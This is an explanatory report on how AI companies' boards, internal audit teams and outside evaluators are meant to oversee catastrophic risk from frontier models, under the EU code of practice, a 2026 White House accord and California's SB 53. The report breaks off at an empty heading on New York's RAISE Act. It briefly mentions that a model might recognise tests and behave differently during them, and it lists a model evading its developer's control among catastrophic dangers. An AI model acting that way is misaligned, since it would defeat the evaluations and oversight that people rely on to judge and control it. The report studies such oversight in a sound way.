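# Board-level responsibility for catastrophic AI risk, internal audits of safety frameworks and independent assessment of frontier models

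## What does it mean for a board to own catastrophic AI risk?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many researchers, and the companies themselves, worry that these models could cause catastrophic harm, meaning harm that is very large and hard to reverse. A model might help someone make a mass-casualty weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or people might lose control of the system itself. Much of this risk depends on decisions made inside the companies about which dangers to test for, how to interpret the results and whether to release the model.

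Corporate governance is the set of rules and habits that determines who makes a company's decisions and who checks them. Three ideas from that field now recur in AI policy: named executives and directors should be accountable for catastrophic risk, a unit inside the company should check whether it follows its own safety rules, and outside experts should test both the models and the company's controls. These ideas depend on one another, because a director who is accountable for a risk can do little about it without reliable information.

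### Directors and executives

A company's board of directors supervises its management, decides how much risk the company will accept in pursuit of its aims, and can replace the chief executive. The executives run the company from day to day, with authority the board delegates to them. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional association for internal auditors, notes that in some countries the chief executive may sit on the board and even chair it. Boards also form committees, small groups of directors who look more closely at one subject, such as audit, risk or executive pay.

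A board "owns" catastrophic AI risk only in a loose sense. Risk ownership is the duty to manage a risk and answer for the result, and it normally sits with executives, who can change what the company does day to day, while directors oversee them. The board's role is to make sure that someone owns the risk, that the board receives honest information about it, and that someone acts when that information shows a problem.

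### What a safety framework contains

The companies set down their rules on dangerous capabilities in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The core of each is a promise to have certain safeguards in place before going further if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) points out that the 2023 and 2024 versions all contained commitments to pause development and deployment where safeguards fell short.

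The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller list of what a safety framework should contain. Companies can use this European Union code to show that they comply with EU law. Under the chapter, a company sets out when it will run quick tests on a model, for example after a given amount of training computation. It sorts risks into tiers, explains how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and describes the safeguards that each tier calls for. It estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It also states who is responsible for what, whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to proceed, and how it will revise the framework. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework*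 (2025) largely on the code. The example has a separate part on responsibility for risk, which covers resources and workplace culture as well as job descriptions.

A safety framework can fail because the company ignores it or because it was never good enough. An adherence assessment checks whether the company did what the framework requires and, if not, when and why. An adequacy assessment checks whether the framework, if followed, would be enough for the risks. Samwald and colleagues ask for both at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, and sooner if the company has reason to think that adherence or adequacy has materially weakened. The adequacy assessment must also cover the next twelve months, including models the company has not yet built.

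Adherence is easier to check than adequacy because the auditor can compare what the company does with a written standard. Assessing adequacy requires judging how dangerous the models are and how well the safeguards work, which experts disagree about. A company that follows a weak framework exactly would pass an adherence assessment.

### Why directors may not hear

Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. Schuett describes this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal, here the board) is responsible for work that another (the agent, here the executives) does and knows more about. The executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

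AI development makes the problem worse because the people who run the tests during training are often the people who build the model, and they have strong reasons to want it finished and released. Schuett argues that they might play down a worrying result without noticing. A pause would be extremely costly, so everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. They could reach that conclusion without lying, by repeatedly interpreting ambiguous results generously.

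Test results are often ambiguous. Some capabilities appear without warning as models grow, and nobody knows exactly how much laboratory tests reveal about a model's behaviour in the real world. A model might eventually learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it. Companies therefore don't fully understand their own models, and better reporting can tell directors only what someone at the company already knows.

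OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is the usual cautionary example. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of them then had to leave too. They reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and even lied to them. Schuett warns that many details were not public when he wrote and that nobody can tell what an internal audit function would have changed, which seems right. Still, the episode shows how much can depend on whether directors trust the information they receive.

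The usual tools of risk management were developed to help an organisation reach its own objectives, but catastrophic harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. Even a perfectly informed board might accept a risk that those people would refuse.

### The three lines model

Other industries commonly handle the information problem by dividing risk work among people with different interests. The standard scheme is the three lines model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces its first explicit mention to about 2003, in the work of the British financial regulator and of one academic, and its popularity to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. He cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The IIA, which publishes the best-known version, issued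 a new one on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*). Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is unchanged.

The first line consists of the managers who run the activity that creates the risk, which is why they are responsible for managing it. At an AI company, these are the people who train models and turn them into products. Schuett places the lowest level of responsibility with a project's research lead and the highest with an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer.

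Risk staff form the second line. They provide expertise in fields such as security or legal compliance, monitor how managers handle risk, and challenge them when they handle it badly. The head of this group, often a chief risk officer, may report directly to the board. But the IIA holds that, regardless of reporting lines, such staff are "never fully independent from management", because their advice feeds into management's decisions.

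Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both groups. Outside corporate governance, people use the term for any check a company runs on itself, but here it means a specific function whose head reports to the board. The board hires and fires that person, approves the audit plan and its budget, and meets the auditors without management in the room. The auditors stay out of management decisions and decline to vouch for anything they have recently run themselves. According to Schuett, the risk officer reports how large the risk is, and the head of audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

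The board sits above all of them. External assessors come from outside the company, either because a law requires it or because the board or management asks. Some are evaluators, who test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Others are auditors in the stricter sense, who compare the company's claims or controls with stated criteria. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with continuing access to its staff and systems. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe that frontier developers have bought security certificates and outside tests of particular capabilities, but find little evidence that anyone checks whether the companies comply with their safety frameworks.

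Schuett summarizes the many criticisms of the model. Managers in the first line have historically earned more by taking risks than by reducing them. Risk staff can be too close to the profit-makers or lack the skill to challenge them, which is a serious worry where few people understand the technology. How well auditing works depends on the individuals who do it. Several layers of checking may also make everyone feel safe because they assume someone else is looking. Schuett thinks these objections identify real shortcomings but don't invalidate the model.

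The best-known version of the three lines model comes from the auditors' own professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) says the latest IIA papers could be seen as extending audit into work that risk staff commonly do, but Protecht sells software to risk staff, so it also has an interest in the dispute.

### Owning, monitoring, assuring, overseeing

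This scheme involves four roles that people often confuse in ordinary speech. An executive who *owns* a risk can order more safeguards or delay a release, and answers for what follows. Risk staff *monitor* the risk by tracking it, testing the controls and pressing the owner to act. Giving *assurance* means concluding from evidence that a claim is true or a control works, for the benefit of someone who cannot check alone. Directors *oversee* by making sure the others do their jobs and intervening when they do not. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the EU code also has companies assign all four roles.

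Monitoring differs from assurance, although both involve examining controls closely. Risk staff, who do the monitoring, usually helped design the controls, so they would be assessing their own work if they also provided assurance. Oversight differs from assurance because it includes the authority to act. An auditor who finds that a release would break the framework can report this but cannot stop the release. If the directors read the report and do nothing, they have failed at oversight even though they received assurance.

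### An invented example

In this invented example, a company's framework contains a rule on biological weapons. If a model scores 60% or more on a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems, the company may not release it without stronger safeguards. The chief scientific officer must approve the release whatever the score. Three weeks before a planned launch, a tester runs the problems twice. The model scores 52% with ordinary settings and 64% with better prompts and a search tool.

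The tester tells the research lead, whose team has worked towards the launch for months. The lead thinks the search tool makes the higher score unrealistic and passes on only the average, 58%. That opinion is defensible, but the lead has left out the one number that mattered. The risk staff see a figure below the threshold and have no particular reason to ask for the raw results. They may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them. The chief scientific officer, who owns the risk, approves the launch. The board hears at its next quarterly meeting that the model passed every test in the framework.

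Internal audit could still find the 64% if its staff have access to the test logs and know what to look for. Timing is a difficulty, because Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit would come after about three of them. The auditors' conclusion would then depend on the framework's wording. If the rule is that the highest score counts, the company broke it. If the framework has no rule on this, the company adhered to it, but the framework is inadequate.

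The higher score might have reached the board in other ways. An external evaluator might have found it if the company had supplied the right version of the model with the search tool attached, but the report would also have had to go to someone besides the research lead. The tester might also have gone directly to internal audit, which Schuett suggests as a contact point for whistleblowers because management does not control it.

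Suppose instead that everyone learns of the 64% result in time. The chief scientific officer can then delay the launch, add the safeguards, or argue that the test is flawed and the threshold should move. The directors can accept or reject that argument. The outcome still depends on whether someone with authority is willing to hold back a product.

### Four claims to test

People who praise board responsibility often combine several claims that need different evidence. The weakest claim is that the structure exists: a committee has a charter, an executive is named as responsible for the risk, and an audit function has a head. Company documents can usually settle this. Schuett found no sign in public information that frontier developers had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function, but added that they might have kept such structures private or given them other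 names.

A stronger claim is that people follow the structure, for example that the committee meets before a launch and that auditors get the logs they ask for. Minutes, audit reports and staff testimony would help show whether this happens, but companies seldom publish their minutes or audit reports.

The claim that the structure changes decisions goes further, and it requires evidence that the company delayed a release or added a safeguard because of that structure. If a board has never blocked anything, it is hard to tell from outside whether the directors approve whatever executives propose or whether executives drop bad plans because they expect the directors to object.

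The hardest claim to establish is that the structure lowers the risk. Catastrophes are rare, so a few years without one prove little. Other industries have used the three lines model for some two decades, yet Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it helps organisations meet their risk objectives, and he notes that randomised trials of how companies organise themselves aren't feasible. A delayed release is good evidence that somebody changed a decision, but it is evidence of lower risk only if the model was dangerous and the company used the time to add a safeguard that works.

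## What does the European Union's code of practice require?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks that come from the most capable models. The Act states these duties briefly, so independent experts wrote a code of practice to supply the detail.

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) proposed separate measures for accountability, internal checking and outside testing. Under Measure 15, a company would give executives responsibility and resources for dealing with systemic risk, and make the board responsible for overseeing it, for example through a risk committee. Under Measure 16, it would assess each year whether its safety framework was adequate and whether it had followed the framework, and present the result to the board. Measure 17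 called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, by outside evaluators or by the AI Office, the unit of the European Commission that supervises these companies. Independent researchers would also be able to study the model after release, and experts might review the safety framework.

The measures were only a few sentences long. Alongside them, the drafters asked how to define adequacy and who would count as an appropriate evaluator in such an immature industry.

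### How the drafts changed

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, open for comment until 15 January 2025, went furthest on corporate structure. It named the three lines model. Under its possible performance indicators, larger companies would appoint a chief risk officer with a well-staffed team, and set up a board committee with an internal audit function reporting directly to it. Directors would receive at least everything the company documented for regulators. Companies would assess their frameworks every six months instead of every year, using their own staff or outsiders, and report the results to the board. One indicator was that the assessments "yield a positive result", which seems a bad target because a company could meet it most easily with a lenient assessor.

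The second draft was more cautious about requiring outside experts. A company would need them before release only for risks where it couldn't show that the model added nothing to the danger from models already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. The drafters explained that AI companies had complained of a shortage of assessors and feared that outside assessment would become, in effect, a licensing system. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The compromise let companies reject an assessor's conclusions if they recorded the disagreement in a report to the AI Office.

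In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators. Its headline commitment on assessing the framework mentioned its adequacy but not adherence to it (separate documents held the detailed measures). But the draft made external assessment before release the default, unless the model could "be deemed sufficiently safe".

Reactions to the third draft were divided. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, but welcomed that companies would find it harder to excuse themselves from external assessment. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that technology trade bodies had called the external assessments burdensome. The European think tank interface wanted a stricter rule that exempted only companies that had searched for four weeks and found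 no qualified assessor.

### Who holds which duty

The final safety chapter, which Samwald and colleagues completed in July 2025, covers responsibility in Commitment 8. Measure 8.1 requires each company to assign four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) across its organisation, from the board down to the operational teams. Those who may hold these duties include internal and external assurance providers, but only "if available".

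Measure 8.1 also offers a safe harbour. The AI Office will presume that a company has fulfilled the measure if it makes the following arrangements, as appropriate for the risks its models pose.

| Role | Who holds it | Examples in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | Risk committee, audit committee |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk | Head of research, head of product |
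| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run those activities | Chief risk officer, vice president for the safety framework |
| Assurance | A party that reports to the board or another independent body, with the support of internal audit or an equivalent | Head of internal audit, a relevant sub-committee |

The ownership rule makes people responsible for the risk even though they may badly want the product released, because they are also able to change the product. They then assign narrower duties to the managers of particular research areas or products. The monitoring rule is meant to balance the owners' interest in release by barring the executive who monitors the risk from also being responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce it. For example, a chief scientist could not also serve as the chief risk officer.

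This separation covers the monitoring executive's own job but not the reporting line, so a chief risk officer could report to a chief executive who is pushing for an early launch. The measure also doesn't give that officer any power to stop a release. Because the table describes a safe harbour, a company that organises itself differently hasn't necessarily broken the code, but it must show that its own arrangement defines responsibilities clearly at every level.

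Small and medium-sized companies face lighter requirements. Such a company can make a single director primarily responsible for oversight, and its board can periodically review its risk processes instead of having an internal audit function.

Measure 8.2 requires the management bodies to oversee whether the people with these duties have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The access to information could help directors and risk staff, but this requirement is weaker than the second draft's indicator, under which the board would have seen whatever the company kept ready for regulators.

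Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture". Suggested signs of one include leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which employees report that they are comfortable raising concerns. Another is not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risk. Non-retaliation was a separate commitment in the third draft, but is only an example in the final text. Employees also have separate protection under the EU's whistleblower directive.

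### Assessing the framework

The final code brought adherence back beside adequacy, in Measure 1.3. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of what can make an assessment due before the usual twelve months are up:

- The company will change how it develops models in a way likely to make the risk unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred that suggests the same, whether it involved the company's own model or a similar one.
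- The risk has changed materially, for instance because a safeguard has stopped working well or a model has gained new capabilities.

The second example means that a company can't ignore a rival's accident if the rival's model closely resembles its own.

The adherence part must record every breach since the last assessment, with the reasons, and anything the company still needs to do to keep following the framework. If either points to a risk of future breaches, the company makes a remediation plan, so a breach it regards as a one-off may not need one. The company then updates the framework "without undue delay" and logs what it changed and why.

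Measure 1.3 does not specify who should carry out the assessment. The team that wrote the framework, internal audit or an outside firm could do it, with very different degrees of independence and different methods (a later section describes how an audit team would work). The measure also does not specify who should receive the result. The first two drafts required companies to send it to the board, but that requirement was later removed. Under Measure 8.1, someone must still give the board assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate. The framework assessment would be an obvious basis for that assurance, but the code does not require anyone to use it that way. The chapter mentions a board approving the assessment only once, as an example of what a small company might do.

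The AI Office doesn't automatically receive the assessment either. Companies send the office their framework and any updates within five business days, and must be able to produce evidence of their main risk processes and decisions if it asks. The office might not see a record of breaches until then.

The code is stronger in cases like that of the invented company in the previous section, whose research lead passed on an average of 58% and left out the 64%. Before release, every company must give the AI Office a Model Report with all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how it ran the tests. It must also test the model with the tools that users are likely to have. If the product was going to include a search tool, the lead could hardly dismiss a score because the tester had attached one. But the code doesn't require anyone to give the directors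 a copy of the Model Report, so the AI Office might learn of the 64% before the board did.

### When outsiders must test the model

Appendix 3.5 requires companies to have independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risk, in addition to their own teams. This external testing is part of the full risk assessment that a company must complete before placing a model on the market and again after certain later changes. The requirement for external testing has two exceptions.

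One exception applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm, find that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that add no material risk. A model that clearly advances the frontier shouldn't qualify, but a series of small advances might, because a model that completes the full assessment using this exception can apparently become the reference for the next one. The company makes the comparison itself and must justify it in the Model Report.

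The other exception applies when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it finds none who are suitable, it may go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. The 20 business days match the four-week search that interface had proposed, but interface wanted a failed search to be the only exception.

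Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. An independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. It is harder to say whether an evaluator that gets most of its income from AI companies meets that definition, a question discussed in a later section.

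Appendix 3.4 requires the company to give evaluators adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before answering) and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The version with fewer safeguards matters because a refusal can hide a dangerous capability. Evaluators also need relevant training data, earlier test results, computing power and engineering help. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. A company that allowed only five days would have to explain why that was enough.

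After release, Measure 3.5 requires companies to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless it counts as similarly safe or safer. Companies must not take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

Outside scrutiny is narrower in the final text than in the first draft, under which experts might have reviewed the company's framework and safety reports as well as the model. The final text firmly requires outside tests of the model and its safeguards, but requires outside assurance about the company's own risk processes only "as appropriate". An outside team could therefore find that a model is dangerous without examining whether the company followed its own rules.

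Evaluators cannot veto the company's decision to proceed with a model. The company attaches any available external reports to its Model Report, subject to confidentiality, and describes whether and how the evaluators' input informed that decision. The AI Office normally receives this material by the time the model goes on the market, but the code does not require the office's approval before release.

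### Voluntary code, binding law

No company has to sign the code. The binding duties are in Article 55 of the AI Act. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't mention risk committees or chief risk officers. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign can show compliance by adhering to the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other means. Samwald and colleagues add that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, as the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains.

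The Commission lists 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter is optional for the signatories that don't build models with systemic risk, so it may bind fewer than 21 companies. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) reported shortly before the Act's duties began to apply. Meta refused to sign any of the code, which it considered too restrictive. TechInformed noted that the early list contained no Chinese companies, and large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are still missing from the Commission's list.

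The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

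These fines are for breaches of the Act, not of the code, so the Commission couldn't fine a signatory merely for having no risk committee. It would have to show that the company had failed in a legal duty, such as the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, though the missing committee might serve as evidence. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. This is consistent with Bertuzzi's (2025) report, in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

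So far the Commission's visible work has mostly been preparation. Together with the AI Board, which represents the member states, it confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories on applying the code consistently, and the office has acknowledged that companies may need time to implement some measures. In September 2026, the Commission's page on the code mentioned no investigation or fine. This is weak evidence about enforcement, because the Commission might announce such a step elsewhere and had held its new powers for only a few weeks.

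### How much is left to the companies

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter requires more than companies were already doing on some subjects, but not on others. The Ada Lovelace Institute said the third draft drew largely on existing company practices and earlier voluntary pledges. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared each measure in that draft with companies' public documents. Such a comparison can show which measures have precedents in those documents, but not whether companies did what they said they would.

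The code seems to go beyond earlier practice on corporate structure. The safe harbour in Measure 8.1 describes roughly the structures that Schuett had looked for at frontier developers but found no public sign of.

Many of the duties apply only "as appropriate", so a company might agree to all this and change little. But the glossary defines an appropriate measure as one that is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The AI Office can apply that test for itself, and a company can't satisfy it just by saying that a measure was inconvenient. Some rules are also fairly strict, such as the twelve-month limit on framework assessments and the ban on combining the monitoring role with research or product work.

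Discretion is widest for internal audit and outside assurance, where the glossary is less helpful. A measure can be appropriate because it follows "best practice", which the drafters define as what providers of these models accept as best. If no provider has a strong internal audit function, best practice will be a low standard. The AI Office could still appeal to the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice and including research on governance. But it would then have to argue that a particular kind of audit function is necessary for managing systemic risk, with little direct evidence from AI companies.

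## What do the White House accord and American state laws require?

The EU's code of practice is voluntary but backed by a binding law. Its closest national counterpart in the United States is a one-page pledge with no statutory backing, and the binding US rules come from individual states.

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the pledge on 29 September 2026. Its full title is *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, and Trump posted it on Truth Social, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

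The chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed the accord for their companies, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon have signed the EU code, which Meta refused to sign.

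### The four layers

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces the main passages. Each company commits itself to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
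2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external assessors. It oversees them all and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

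This closely resembles the three lines model, but the second layer is hard to place in it. The team in that layer seems to be an internal audit function, because the fourth layer refers to internal auditors. Yet the team must also make sure that problems get fixed, which is partly management's job, and the accord does not require it to be independent of management. A company could apparently meet the commitment with risk staff who report to the head of research, which the IIA would not call internal audit.

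The test in the second and third layers is whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company builds a monitor to catch half of all attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks. If the monitor catches half, it works as intended, even if half is far too few. An assessor could raise that problem, but the accord calls for something closer to an adherence assessment than an adequacy assessment. The accord also doesn't mention safety frameworks, which would at least give the assessor a written standard.

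The accord doesn't name an executive who must take responsibility for the risk. It gives the board committee a strong duty to ensure that the company fixes problems, but doesn't say that the company must fix them before a release.

The accord is more direct than the EU code about what information directors receive. Under the code, a company does not have to give its board the Model Report that it sends to the AI Office. Under the accord, the committee hears from both the people who run the controls and those who check them. Hearing from both might have helped in the hypothetical case of the biological weapons test, but if the research lead wrote the testing team's report, the directors could still have received only the average score.

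### The first deadlines

The accord set no dates, but officials from the administration's AI task force agreed some with the companies on 3 December 2026. Trump created the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Its stated job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, so it is not primarily a safety regulator.

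According to Reuters' account of the White House statement, which CNA and The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) both carried, the companies are to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the accord. The statement lists SpaceX among the companies instead of xAI, which SpaceX has taken over.

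The companies must also announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls" by the end of December, according to the statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. So the December deadline is for a plan, and the controls may come much later.

The auditor is due a month before the standards, and until the standards exist it has little to compare the controls with. The gap may be harmless, since a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works and could help it write the standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, which also includes outside audits, for a similar problem with the order of steps: the proposal "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence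 with unstated prerequisites".

None of the announced deadlines requires a finished audit. A company could meet both by signing a contract with an auditor, writing some minimum standards and holding one committee meeting. Missing the meeting would not break the company's promise, because it promised only to aim for one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which described the dates as deadlines for four central goals of a "nonbinding accord".

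The statement also describes the auditor's job differently from the accord. In September the companies promised an assessment of their controls, but in December they promised an auditor "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls is work for an auditor in the strict sense, while monitoring model safety sounds more like an evaluator's job. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows either.

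The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, may supply some of the missing detail. The companies agreed to coordinate their work through it and stressed the need for auditing standards for internal controls, according to *EUA*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. If it does, the companies being audited would have a large part in writing the standards.

### What the accord leaves open

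According to the National Law Review, the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no method for their work. Each company hires its own auditors without needing government approval. A later section covers the dispute over who should pay them. No one has to publish the audit reports, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

Companies face no penalty for breaking the accord, and no federal agency supervises compliance. The accord also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Directors who respond to a bad report by requesting another in six months might therefore reasonably claim to be overseeing the matter.

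It is also unclear who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", as the accord requires. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises this question in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* and asks whether a favourable audit would protect a company from government action. If it did, companies would have a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

### Is a voluntary promise worth having?

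Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president made clear on the day of the signing that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball takes the accord to mean that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

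This approach has a reasonable case behind it. AI changes quickly, and the companies know things about their models that regulators don't. A law that prescribed particular safeguards could be out of date within a year or two, whereas a promise to have working controls and let an outsider check them would still make sense. The Cato Institute also likes that companies can choose an auditor without a government licence, because licensing can keep newcomers out. Companies could also start at once, without waiting for Congress.

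The promise may also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive the public, and the Cato Institute notes that the agency might punish a company that publicly made these commitments and then ignored them. Courts might come to treat the four layers as normal practice and ask why a company that caused harm had not followed them.

This seems most plausible for concrete promises, such as hiring an outside auditor, because a false claim to have done so would be fairly easy to expose. It would be much harder to prove that a company had lied about having "robust" controls, since the word could cover almost anything. Enforcement would also depend on whether the FTC chose to bring a case. The Cato Institute also worries that, with no stated limits on its powers, the government could use the accord as an excuse to punish companies it dislikes.

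A voluntary accord also covers only the companies that sign it. A new developer could build an equally dangerous model next year without having promised anything. Smaller companies had no part in writing the terms, which may later become the industry standard. In August, before the accord, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were already unhappy that the government had not published its rules for frontier models.

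The signatories accept in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the accord would have been a useful trial. But it could also weaken the case for a law by making the problem look solved. The outcome probably depends on whether the first audits find problems and whether outsiders learn of them.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

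The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

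A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, and reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. It must also describe the company's internal governance practices and its use of third parties to assess the risks and safeguards. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

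SB 53 thus makes a company's own policy legally binding, but it lets the company decide most of the content. The framework must describe internal governance, but the law does not require an internal audit function, a risk committee or outside testing. However, when a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved, even if it used none.

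The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover. The penalty would matter little to the largest developers, though they might care about the publicity.

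SB 53 involves boards most directly through its whistleblower rules. A large developer must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a breach of the Act. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with anyone accused in it. This gives directors information that does not depend on the research lead's summary. A quarterly update may still come too late in the invented example, where the launch was only three weeks away.

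### Who would do the checking

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. The state's SB 53 has no such requirement, but Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A fixed timetable prevents a company from having an audit only when it expects a good result. But annual audits need enough competent auditors and some agreement on what they should check.

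Two California bills from 2025, neither of which became law that year, address the supply of assessors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits over harm from their models. That would give companies a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but a careless certifier could leave injured people with a weaker claim. The more modest AB 1405 would create a state registry in which AI auditors enrol and let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors. A registry makes auditors easier to find and discipline, but enrolment does not show that an auditor knows how to test a frontier model.

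### New York's RAISE Act

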